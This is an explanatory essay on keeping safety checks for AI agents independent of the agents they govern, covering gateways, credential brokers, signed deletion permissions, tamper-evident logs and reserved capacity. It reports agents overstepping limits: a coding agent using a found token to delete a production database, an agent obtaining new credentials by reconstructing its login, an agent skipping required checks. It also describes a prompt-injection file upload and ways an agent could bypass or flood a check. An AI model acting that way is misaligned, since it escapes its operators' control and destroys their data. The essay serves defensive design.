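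The results are less favourable on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to keep planning as it learns more. Attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often needed an effect that was still on hold. In a third benchmark, an attacking model rewrote its planted instructions over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% with no defence.

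These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so effects had no boundary to cross. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to turn each simulated call into an event for the monitor. The attack figures therefore measure how well the policy and the reviewer decide, and none of the benchmark figures tests the virtual machine or the confinement guarantee. The study does not cover escape from the virtual machine.

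*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a dedicated gateway between an agent's host and the control system for scientific instruments. The paper draws on agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Instruments there run on EPICS, a control system in which each motor position or shutter state is a named variable that programs can read or write. By default, the gateway would let the agent read a chosen set of variables and write to none. Staff would open individual variables for writing when a workflow needs them.

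The gateway would apply the same limits whichever harness or script the agent used, and a change to the agent's code could not lift them. It would also give the facility one place to log the agent's traffic and limit its rate. Du and colleagues treat checks inside tools as a second layer, and want hard physical limits, such as how far and how fast a motor may travel, set in firmware or the control layer where possible. The gateway is a proposal without measurements, and it would work only if the agent's host had no other network route to the instruments.

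The same paper shows how easily a check can miss traffic. The facility's queue server runs one instrument operation at a time, which prevents two programs from moving the same equipment at once. But it only controls requests that go through the queue, so a program that connects to EPICS directly can still move a motor in the middle of somebody else's scan. Du and colleagues therefore want the lock as close to the instrument as possible, at a point that agents, notebooks and human operators all go through. The server company's equivalent is a storage system that accepts deletion commands only from the proxy.

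### Claude Cowork and the virtual machine that would not start

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs on the user's computer. Anthropic did not want to rely on users to judge shell commands, so it put the first version in a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine can access the folder the user has chosen and a settings folder, while login credentials stay on the host.

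Cowork has six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside the kernel inside the virtual machine and would still work if an agent gained administrator rights there. The other four depend on that kernel, so an assessment of Cowork against such an agent should not count them. Anthropic keeps these four minimal because it relies mainly on the outer two.

In the original version of Cowork, the virtual machine also ran the agent loop, which sends prompts to the model and carries out the tool calls it returns. Any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable, and the agent could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It judges the security impact minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach.

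The move gave up some protection. In the original version, no program outside the virtual machine could grant an exception. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, its coding agent, where a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the sandbox for each command. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork's loop now handles model output on the host, so its safety depends partly on what the loop can do there. Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which connect the agent to other programs, onto the host. It treats them like any other software a user might install, and their effects no longer cross the virtual machine's boundary.

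A separate flaw concerned the traffic that the boundary allowed. Cowork has to call Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of permitted destinations included them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account, even though the sandbox was working as designed.

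KAIROS appears to have the same gap. It logs traffic to the model's provider but releases all of it, on the assumption that the provider is not working with the attacker. The Cowork upload required an account with the provider but not the provider's help.

Anthropic's fix was another proxy, which rejects any request to Anthropic's servers that does not carry the session's own token. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. That location makes sense for identifying a request's source, but an agent that took over the guest kernel could presumably interfere with the proxy. A check that runs farther from the system can lack information it needs, and the virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from companies' security software.

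Anthropic found the hypervisor and gVisor dependable across its products, but the proxy it had written itself to enforce the list of destinations failed. A company building its own check could use a well-tested product for the isolation layer and spend most of its review time on the code it adds.

### Separate releases

A check and an agent on different machines can still fail together if the same software release reaches both. The check therefore needs its own deployment pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and install a program. Its operators should pin versions, which means recording exactly which version runs and changing it only on purpose. They should also stage each rollout by installing a new version on a few machines and waiting before installing it on more. Keeping the agent's releases out of that waiting period helps because any error then has one likely cause.

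After its faulty control plane change of July 2025, OpenAI added safeguards to prevent the cluster for low-priority work from managing production models, and began moving the remaining production workloads to a dedicated control plane. It also started work on a circuit breaker to halt large unintended changes. A stop service should have at least as much protection as a production model, and it should not share a control plane with the workloads it may have to stop.

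Some shared services are easy to overlook because neither team owns them. A configuration push can send one wrong value to every machine in the company within seconds. If the check finds the storage system by name, it depends on the name service that turns names into network addresses. Programs on different machines often identify each other by certificates from a certificate authority, and if the authority's own certificate expires, the proxy and the decision point can reject each other's messages. The company can avoid these shared dependencies by shipping the check's configuration with the check's own releases, using fixed addresses and running a small certificate authority for the check alone.

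Configuration can also come from the side the check is supposed to constrain. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a code repository contained an attacker's settings file, which defined a command to run automatically. Claude Code read the file at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by having Claude Code read such files only after the user agrees.

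### Facebook's outage of October 2021

Recovery tools need the same separation. On 4 October 2021, Facebook went offline, and its engineers lost many of the tools they would normally have used to restore it. Facebook (2021) traces the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. A command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to block such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The exact command, tool and bug remain uncertain, according to Communications of the ACM, and Facebook declined to add to its account. The first failure may therefore have been a faulty check, which separation would not have fixed.

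The next failures came from shared dependencies. Facebook's name servers were at smaller sites, and each site was set to withdraw its servers' address from the internet if it could not reach the data centres. This rule is reasonable when one site has a bad connection, but the whole backbone was down, so every site withdrew at once. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages needed the name service, so they broke too. The out-of-band network, the engineers' backup route for emergencies, was also down.

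Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where security slowed the repair further. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment was designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still considers this security worth the slower recovery, since it helps every day and such outages should be rare. The company had long rehearsed losing a service, a data centre or a whole region, and credits those drills for the smooth restart, but it had never rehearsed losing the backbone.

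The server company would have the same problem if its stop orders travelled over the network that the agent maintains and relied on a name service to reach their targets. A routing mistake by the agent could then block the orders meant to stop it. The company should have at least one way to stop the agent that uses neither that network nor the name service, and the people who may have to use it should already have access to the building.

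### Precedents in plants, reactors and cars

Process engineers have long separated control from protection. In a refinery, the basic process control system keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them. A safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts the process down if a value passes a dangerous limit. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, requires engineers to keep the control system separate and independent enough not to compromise the safety system, unless they build the control system to the same standard.

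IEC 61511 also restricts the sharing of single devices, permitting it only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. A fault in a shared device can both create a danger and disable the protection against it. For example, if one level sensor serves both systems on a tank and sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank and the safety system does not intervene. The American design criteria for nuclear plants, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, also include one on the "Separation of Protection and Control Systems".

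Systems that are separate in a design can still be damaged by the same physical event. On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole where cables passed through a wall. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) describes how they used a candle flame to look for air leaks. The temporary seal caught fire. The workers fought the fire on their side of the wall, apparently without realising that a draught was carrying it through to the other side, where it damaged control cables for two reactors.

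The plant had backups for its safety systems, but cables for both ran through the area that burned. According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), the fire disabled all of the emergency core cooling systems for Unit 1 and most of those for Unit 2. This was a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several components that were assumed to be independent. The operators shut Unit 1 down by hand and cooled it with relief valves and pumps that normally did other jobs. That equipment worked because it was different from the emergency systems and depended on different cables. An operator of AI agents could likewise keep two different ways to stop them, such as revoking their access to the model and cutting their network connection.

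Guidance on keeping electrical systems physically independent existed by February 1974, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), but binding and detailed fire rules came only in 1980. The new rules require redundant equipment in the same fire area to be separated, according to a document hosted by EFMR, a group that monitors nuclear plants. The options include a barrier that withstands fire for three hours, or more than 20 feet of space free of combustible material, with fire detectors and automatic suppression. The NRC also applied the rule to nearby non-safety circuits whose faults could disable the redundant equipment.

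Adding distance after the fire was expensive. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the fire caused $10 million in direct losses and $300–500 million in indirect losses, in 1976 dollars, and that every commercial nuclear plant in the United States had to modify its fire protection.

Carmakers build the same controller millions of times, so they have had to find cheaper ways to separate the check from the system. German manufacturers developed the three-level E-Gas concept for engines with electronic throttles. The first level runs the engine. The second calculates how much torque the driver's pedal position permits and compares this with the torque the engine is producing. The first two levels run on the same processor. The third tests that processor with the help of a separate monitoring chip, which sends it questions and can cut the power to the throttle if the answers are wrong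 or late.

This design keeps the detailed check close to the data and puts only a small, simple part outside. The chip needs no driving logic, so it can be cheap and easy to verify. An AI operator could copy the pattern with a small outside program that cuts the agent off whenever the main check stops answering test requests correctly. But E-Gas protects against faults, not against an opponent. A faulty processor is unlikely to keep answering correctly, whereas an agent that had taken over the machine might answer every test request correctly while ignoring the check.

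### Can a privileged guard endanger what it guards?

A check that can stop a system can also stop it by mistake, and giving the check more power makes the mistake worse. An example is the failure on 19 July 2024 of CrowdStrike's security software, which monitors computers for attacks. On Windows, part of the software runs in the kernel, where it can monitor most activity and is hard for an attacker to disable. That morning, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty content file, which defined what the software should look for. The software tried to read a value that was not there, and because it was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected. Many crashed again at each restart, so staff had to repair them by hand.

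The incident is a strong argument against putting a complex check in the most privileged part of the machine it protects, but a weaker one against separate checks, because CrowdStrike's software had great power over its host and was barely separated from it. If the server company's proxy crashes, the agent's deletions stop but the servers keep running. The company can repair the proxy without first restoring every machine behind it.

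CrowdStrike's release process made the damage much more widespread. The company tested and staged new versions of its program but sent content files of this kind to customers without a staged rollout. The faulty file reached millions of machines in the little more than an hour before the company withdrew it. CrowdStrike later introduced staged deployment for these files too. Operators of an invariant service should treat a new rule or an updated list of signatories as a release, since a bad rule can do as much harm as bad code.

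Running the check far from the system does not remove all the danger. Wherever it runs, a stop service that controls every agent in the company could halt them all after one wrong order. A proxy that carries all storage traffic could take down every application that reads from the disks. To limit this risk, the server company can send only deletions and other destructive commands through the proxy and block them on every other route. It can also divide the agents among several stop services, so that a faulty release halts only one group at a time.

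## Which credentials should each side hold?

A separate cloud account does not protect the check if the agent has a password that opens both accounts. A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof that its holder may act, such as a password, a signing key or an access token (a string of characters that a program sends with its requests). Two rules keep credentials from undoing the separation:

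1. The governed runtime holds no credential that can change, stop or impersonate the check.
2. The check, or a broker behind it, holds the credentials for dangerous actions. A credential broker is a service that uses a credential on behalf of other programs without handing it over.

The agent should not hold control credentials because even a correct check fails when its assumptions are false, and an agent that can log in as the check's administrator can make almost any of them false. If the agent can change the check, it can add its own key to the list of signatories. If it can stop the check, a later stop order has no effect. If it can impersonate the check, it can leave the real one running and send its own verdicts to the storage system.

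If the agent has none of these powers but does have an administrator key for the storage system, a single routing change can let it bypass the check, even though the check is intact. If only the broker has the storage key, a deletion request that arrives by a forgotten route carries no valid credential, so the storage system returns an error instead of deleting anything.

### A token in an unrelated file

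An agent effectively holds every credential it can find, including those nobody meant to give it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it met a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted volume deletions. The agent deleted the production volume with a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

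Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway's API carried out the deletion at once. The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, believed that the volume's backups were deleted too and that his latest usable copy was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway has since recovered the data.

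Crane complains that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. The narrower tokens restrict where they can be used, but apparently not what they can do there. A project token created to manage domains might therefore still have been able to delete that project's volumes.

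Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and the company now applies the same delay to deletion requests from programs. The delay helps no matter who has the token, so it is an easy addition to the server company's design. But it protects the data only if the agent has no credential that lets it shorten the delay or permanently delete the held data early.

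### Using a credential without having it

An agent may also obtain a credential that was not already on its machine. Microsoft describes an early test of its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. When the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired, it read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk. An inventory of the credentials Microsoft had issued to the agent would not have included these tokens.

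Instructions to a model are weak protection for a credential it can read. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like ordinary set-up instructions. One step asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, a filter had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

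Microsoft's redesign puts the agent's tools in a small virtual machine and keeps the real credentials outside it. When a tool such as git asks for a credential, it receives a handle, a placeholder that is useless anywhere else, and attaches it to its request. At the edge of the virtual machine, a proxy checks that the handle matches the request and, if it does, replaces the handle with a short-lived real credential. Each handle works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. For example, a handle for pushing code to one repository cannot push to another. Existing tools need no changes.

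The arrangement does not cover secrets that appear in the ordinary data an agent reads. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's password in a code repository, quoted it in its findings and stored it in its memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them.

A broker also doesn't prevent an agent from making a bad decision with a proper credential. Microsoft had told the agent to run five safety checks before switching off a virtual machine and releasing its resources. A logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the case resembled an earlier one in which the action had been safe. Microsoft currently requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. It publishes no measurements of how well its design works, and it acknowledges that until recently agents could use another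 channel to take an action blocked in one tool. The broker therefore needs to be backed by an authorization decision that covers every channel.

### The deletion, message by message

In a second version of the server company example, deleting the old order records is justified. The agent sends the proxy a request that names the volume. The agent's credential identifies it but gives it no rights over storage. The proxy forwards the request to the decision point, which determines that the deletion would be irreversible and requests approval from an authorised person.

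The approver signs with a key on a device that the agent does not administer. The device should show the decision point's description of the volume and its backups, not the agent's, since an agent could describe a production volume as scratch space. The signature proves that somebody used the key, but not that they read the request. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. It is therefore best to require signatures only in rare cases, such as irreversible deletions.

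Having verified the approval, the decision point issues a permission *p* = (*action*, *volume*, *service*, *n*, *t*). It contains the action, the volume's permanent identifier, the storage service that may act on it, a serial number *n* and an expiry time *t*, say 60 seconds away. The decision point signs all five fields together with its private key, which produces a signature *σ*. The proxy passes *p* and *σ* to the storage service along with the delete command *c*. The storage service runs *c* only if all of these conditions hold:

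- *σ* is a valid signature on *p* under the decision point's public key;
- *c* asks for exactly the action and volume in *p*;
- *p* names this storage service;
- the time is earlier than *t*;
- *n* is not on the list of serial numbers already used.

Each field in the permission prevents a particular attack. If the permission gave the volume's name instead of its permanent identifier, an agent that could rename volumes might attach the approved name to a different one. The storage service must record *n* before it deletes anything, in a single step that two simultaneous requests cannot both complete. If it crashes after recording the number, the company must request a new permission, which is inconvenient but safe. The decision point and the storage service each send an entry to the log.

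An attacker on the network, or the agent itself, might forge one of these messages, resend an old one or hold one back. The table shows the effect of each attempt.

| Message | Forged | Replayed | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from the agent | Another program gets its request judged but still lacks an approval | The decision point judges it again and asks for a new approval | The disk stays full for longer |
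| Approval from a person | The decision point accepts it, and the company loses the data | One approval covers a second deletion, unless the decision point tracks serial numbers | The deletion may go ahead after somebody has erased the last backup, unless the decision point looks again |
| Permission from the decision point | The storage service deletes the volume without any decision | The storage service finds the serial number on its list and refuses | The storage service refuses it once it has expired |
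| Log entry | Investigators see an approval that nobody gave | One deletion looks like two | Staff learn of the deletion late |

The two private keys need the most protection because an attacker would need one of them to forge an approval or a permission. The storage service has only the public key, which can verify permissions but not create them. If it used a shared password instead, anyone who broke into it could issue permissions.

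The scheme fails if the agent administers the storage service's machines, because it could then replace the public key, set back the clock or erase the disks directly. The ban on control credentials therefore covers the machines that enforce the verdict as well as those that run the check. Stop orders also differ from deletions because the attacker's best option is to delay them, since the agent keeps running until the order arrives.

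*Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation*, published by InfoQ, gives a working example of a similar chain. The agent has no infrastructure credentials. It submits a planned change with a hash (a short fingerprint of the plan's contents), and a policy engine checks that somebody has registered the hash. Approved jobs go into a queue, and a short-lived program called a runner executes them. For risky changes, the gateway would wait for a signed approval token from an outside system such as Slack or Jira. Whoever administers that system then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

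The example also has no cryptographic link between the approved hash and what the runner executes, as InfoQ acknowledges. The sample runner applies the files in a fixed directory without comparing them with the hash, so an agent that could write to that directory might get a harmless plan approved and then swap the files. InfoQ presents the code as a demonstration and recommends signed plans for serious use. In the server company's version, the storage service prevents this by comparing the command with the permission at the moment of deletion.

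### Confused deputies and permitted destinations

An agent without dangerous credentials can still cause harm through a program that has them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

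A confused deputy is a program that can be led to use its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to an object that also carries the right to use it. A user would give the compiler an open file instead of a file name, and could not give it a file they could not open themselves. The signed permission works similarly, because the storage service acts on the authority in the message, not on the general permissions of whoever delivers it.

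*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, proves that capabilities and ordinary access lists are fundamentally different. It also formally defines when a program is free of confused deputy attacks, and relates this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted inputs can influence trusted results. This integrity is hard to achieve for an AI agent because untrusted text influences most of what it does.

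The server company could have this problem with its backup service. The agent is allowed to call the service to list backups, but the service also accepts changes to the retention period (how long it keeps old copies) at the same network address. If the agent sets that period to zero days to free disk space, the backup service uses its own valid credential to erase every backup overnight. To prevent this, the storage service should require a signed permission for irreversible deletions from every caller, including the backup service.

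Allowing a caller to contact a destination also lets it use every function it can reach there. Anthropic drew this conclusion from the Claude Cowork upload, in which permission to reach Anthropic's servers also allowed sending files to any customer's account.

Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine did not help in that case because the attacker had supplied a credential. Anthropic's new proxy requires the session's own token. It also blocks request headers that could turn the server into another deputy by making it fetch material on the caller's behalf.

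In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, recommends making a gateway the only opening in the agent's environment. The gateway would limit both which tools the agent can call and what it may ask of them, such as refunds below a fixed amount. He says the tools must also resist such misuse as deputies, but thinks cloud services have already done much of this work because they assume that clients may be malicious. That assumption protects a service's customers from one another, but gives less protection to a customer whose own agent is giving the data away. In the upload case, the service put the files into exactly the account that the credential named.

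An agent that several people share can also be a deputy. A junior employee might ask it to do something only an administrator may do, or teach it a habit that affects an administrator's later session. Microsoft says the environment may narrow a caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. Before the model starts to reason, the caller's role determines which tools, credentials and memories the agent has during that session.

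### Where separate accounts meet again

To find the administrators that its separate accounts share, the company can start with the set of credentials the agent can read or use. It then adds every credential that somebody with that set could read, reset or issue, and repeats this step with the larger set until the set stops growing. The final set must contain no control credentials.

For the server company, the search may be short. The agent updates all the servers, including the one that runs the identity provider, the service through which staff log in to everything else. Whoever controls that server can reset the cloud administrator's password, log in as the administrator, and use the decision point's signing key, which is in the cloud's key storage. The agent could therefore use its right to install updates to approve deletions.

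The company can break the chain by taking the identity provider off the agent's list of servers, or by giving the check's administrators separate logins. It can move the signing key into a hardware device that produces signatures but never releases the key, and require two people to approve any change to who may use it. It should also review account recovery methods, because an agent that administers the mail server can read password-reset messages.

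The cloud provider still controls all of these accounts. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. The fund had copies in more than one region, but Google Cloud deleted those too, and the data survived because the fund had a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google Cloud took Railway itself offline by blocking its account. Neither event involved an attack or an AI agent, but both are reasons to keep one backup, and one means of stopping the agent, outside the provider that hosts both the agent and the check.

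Someone will always have top-level access, even if it is only the person who can close the company's account with its provider. The company can still make sure that nothing in the agent's final set of credentials can be used to gain that access, and that no single top-level login can remove both the agent's limits and the record of their removal.

### Triton and the right to reprogram a safety system

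In 2017, attackers reprogrammed the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These were Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric, designed to shut the process down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the attacks to June and August and attributes them to a Russian government research institute. The attackers moved from the office network through the plant's control network to the safety system. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes the security firm FireEye as saying that the attackers gained remote access to the engineering workstation, the computer staff use to program the safety controllers.

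From there, they needed no password for the controllers, because the programming protocol required no authentication, according to *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems. Operators could restrict the protocol to certain network addresses, but they had to include the workstation's. Later controllers require signed programs. ICS-CERT regards this as a stopgap at best, because an attacker on the workstation could use the signing certificates stored there. The server company would make the same mistake if it kept the decision point's signing key on a machine that the agent maintains.

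The controllers did have one barrier that could not be changed over the network, a physical key on the front panel. Nobody can reprogram them when the key is in the "run" or "remote" position. According to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, said that the plant had left the key in the "program" position and had connected the safety system to an enterprise-level network zone. Schneider Electric had an interest in blaming its customer, and Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* reports that the attack also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controllers. The ability to reprogram the controllers over the network was therefore a large part of the cause, but not all of it. Once installed, the malware could accept commands whatever the position of the key.

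The FBI says that bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, which several controllers detected, and the plant went into a safe state. The investigation that followed uncovered the attack. ICS-CERT points out that losing the safety system would not by itself have caused an accident, because the safety system does not run the process. The danger would have come from a second fault or attack while the protection was gone. In *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) later confirmed an intrusion by the same attackers at another facility.

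The plant's safety system had its own controllers, as process engineers recommend, but anyone who took over the engineering workstation could reprogram them. At the server company, the pipeline that installs new versions of the check plays the same role as that workstation. Protecting the machines that run the check does little good if the agent can push code to the pipeline or persuade one of the pipeline's users to run a script.

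### Emergency access

Operators sometimes need to bypass their own check. The decision point may have a bug that blocks every deletion while the disks fill up, or an outage may lock the administrators out of the identity provider. Many organisations therefore keep an emergency account, often called break-glass access after the glass covers on fire alarms. It has to work when the normal controls fail, so it is usually among the organisation's most powerful credentials.

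An agent that gains access to the break-glass account can use that one credential to switch off the check and approve its own actions. Staff may use the account for convenience when a deadline is close, or forget to close it afterwards, as with the Triconex key. An agent can also ask a person to use it. Microsoft's researcher completed a login that the agent had requested, and a tired engineer might similarly use the account because an agent has reported an emergency.

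It helps to have separate emergency credentials for stopping the server agent and for bypassing the deletion rule. Stopping the agent by mistake delays some maintenance, so many people can hold a credential that only stops it. Lifting the deletion rule can cause permanent loss, so the company should make that credential much harder to use. It could divide the credential between two people, keep it offline, and limit it to one action with a short expiry.

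The FBI's advice on safety controllers also applies well to emergency credentials. The FBI recommends an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller's key is in the "program" position, a formal procedure for changing key positions, and regular audits of the physical keys. At the server company, any use of the emergency credential should alert people who did not request it, and staff should replace the credential afterwards. They should also practise using it, since an untested credential may not work in an outage.

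An emergency account should not depend on the identity provider, or it will fail when that service fails. But the identity provider does not monitor local accounts, and a local account may keep working after its holder has left the company. The separate alarm and the audits are meant to compensate for these risks.

### Logs that the agent cannot edit

A log is useful for investigating an agent only if the agent cannot rewrite it. The decision point and the storage service should therefore write to a log service using credentials that let them add entries but not change or delete them. The agent needs no credential for this log. It can record its own account of its actions in a separate log, which investigators should treat as a claim by the agent.

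SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. Its control AU-9 protects audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. An optional enhancement, AU-9(1), adds write-once media, which hardware prevents anyone from overwriting, according to Open Security Architecture's copy of the catalogue. AU-9(2) requires storing audit records in a repository on a physically different system from the one under audit. This is meant to keep a break-in on the audited system from also compromising its records, according to the text reproduced in STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*.

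AU-9(2) lets each organisation choose how often to copy the records across. If the server company copied them once a day, an agent with access to the original could change up to a day's entries before the next copy. Sending each entry as soon as it is written would leave the agent much less time to change it.

Two other controls concern the check itself. SC-3 requires organisations to isolate security functions from the rest of a system, and its enhancement SC-3(2) requires them to isolate functions that enforce access from other security functions as well. AC-5, on separation of duties, includes having different people administer access control and audit. Under these controls, the person who can edit the company's list of signatories should not be able to erase the record of the edit.

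For many systems, the catalogue sets a lower standard than an agent with administrator rights calls for. CSF Tools' *Security Function Isolation* shows SC-3 as mandatory only in the High baseline, the set of controls for systems whose failure would do the most damage, and STIGViewer lists AU-9(2) only under High. The discussion of SC-3 also accepts file permissions and memory protection as common ways to isolate security functions. An agent that administers the operating system can override both, so a system can comply with SC-3 and still leave its check exposed to that agent.

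A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log. Each entry *e*ᵢ gets a fingerprint *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ), where *H* is a hash function that combines the previous fingerprint with the new entry. Altering or removing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. If the company regularly sends the latest fingerprint to somebody outside the log service, that person can detect even a rewrite by the log's own administrator. The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

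Comparing two independent records can reveal deletions that the check did not permit. Every irreversible deletion in the storage service's log should match one permission in the decision point's log, with the same serial number. A deletion without a match means that somebody has forged a permission or bypassed the check. The decision point's log should contain serial numbers and fingerprints but no usable credentials, because investigators, and perhaps their own AI tools, will read it. When Anthropic staff used Slack to discuss the prompt from their exercise, one of them pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and could have followed the prompt's instructions. An AI tool can also follow instructions in a log that quotes an agent's requests, so any tool that reads the log should be treated as untrusted too and have no credentials for the check.

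## How does the check keep working when the system is overloaded?

An agent that holds no credential for its check can still disable the check by using up the computing capacity it runs on. Planning for average load does not prevent this, because an emergency often creates the load. An agent caught in a loop may start thousands of jobs, which slow the check down when somebody wants to stop the agent. The remedy is to give the check its own capacity pool, which is computing capacity reserved for one use.

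### A queue with and without a pool

Suppose the server company runs its check on a shared server that can handle 100 requests a second. Ten checks arrive each second, and all other requests come from the agent's ordinary work. For a single server that takes requests in order, queueing theory gives the mean response time, including the wait, as

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of requests the server can handle per second and *λ* is the number that arrive. The formula assumes that arrivals are random and that processing times follow an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. The table compares the shared server with a separate pool that handles 20 requests a second and receives only the ten checks.

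| Other requests per second | Mean response of a check on the shared server | Mean response of a check in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.02 s | 0.1 s |
| 80 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| 85 | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| 89 | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| 95 | Grows without limit | 0.1 s |

The shared server is faster in normal operation, so a team that measures only those conditions will conclude that the pool is not worthwhile. Near the server's limit, four more requests a second make the response five times slower. At 95 other requests a second, 105 arrive in total and the server completes 100, so the backlog grows by five a second. After 20 minutes, 6,000 requests are waiting and a new one takes about 60 seconds to reach the front. The time limit on a stop order in that queue runs out before the server reads it.

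Rare slow answers also matter for a rule with a deadline. Under the same assumptions, the probability that a response takes longer than *t* seconds is e^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*). With 89 other requests, 37% of checks on the shared server take more than a second, compared with about one in 22,000 in the pool.

If the company takes the pool from the existing server, only 80 requests a second remain for other work. A load of 85 requests a second, which the shared server could handle, then gives the agent a backlog that grows for as long as the load lasts. The company can accept that or buy more capacity.

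### Bulkheads

Engineers call this kind of partition a bulkhead, after the walls that divide a ship's hull so that one leak does not sink it. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* describes how a program can run out of connections when a service it calls stops responding. Each unanswered call keeps a connection open, until none are left for services that still work. If each service has its own set of connections, calls to the unresponsive service can use up only that service's set.

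The server company's check could fail this way even on its own machines. The decision point queries the backup catalogue about every deletion. If the catalogue hangs, the pending queries could occupy every connection the check has, including those it needs to carry out a stop order. Stop orders should therefore have their own connections, memory and processor time, separate from those the deletion rule uses. The check's log also needs reserved disk space.

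Microsoft says that less efficient use of resources and added complexity are reasons not to use the pattern. A pool for stop orders will sit idle nearly all the time, so somebody will probably propose letting other work use it.

### Floods of valid requests

A reserved pool keeps out other work, but an agent can still overload it with check requests. Suppose the company runs four agents that each send 2.5 deletion requests a second, and one of them starts repeating a refused request 50 times a second. The pool receives 57.5 requests a second but can answer only 20. Every request is valid, so a filter for malformed traffic won't block any of them.

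A quota for each client solves this. If the company caps every agent at four requests a second, the faulty agent raises the total from the usual 10 requests a second to 11.5, and the mean response time increases from 0.1 to about 0.12 seconds. Even if all four agents reach their caps, the total is 16 requests a second and the mean response time is 0.25 seconds. The storage system must treat a dropped request as a refusal, because otherwise an agent could bypass the check by flooding it.

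The caps also slow down legitimate work. An agent approved to delete 1,000 old volumes would need a little over four minutes to submit all the requests. That delay seems acceptable for irreversible deletions, but a check on every file read would need much higher caps and a larger pool.

An agent that can create accounts can give itself more quota, so the company should count requests from every process and account the agent creates against the agent's own cap. The quota should also reflect how much work each request creates for the check, or the agent can overload the check while staying under its cap. A request to delete a single volume needs one lookup in the catalogue, while a request to delete everything older than a year might need thousands.

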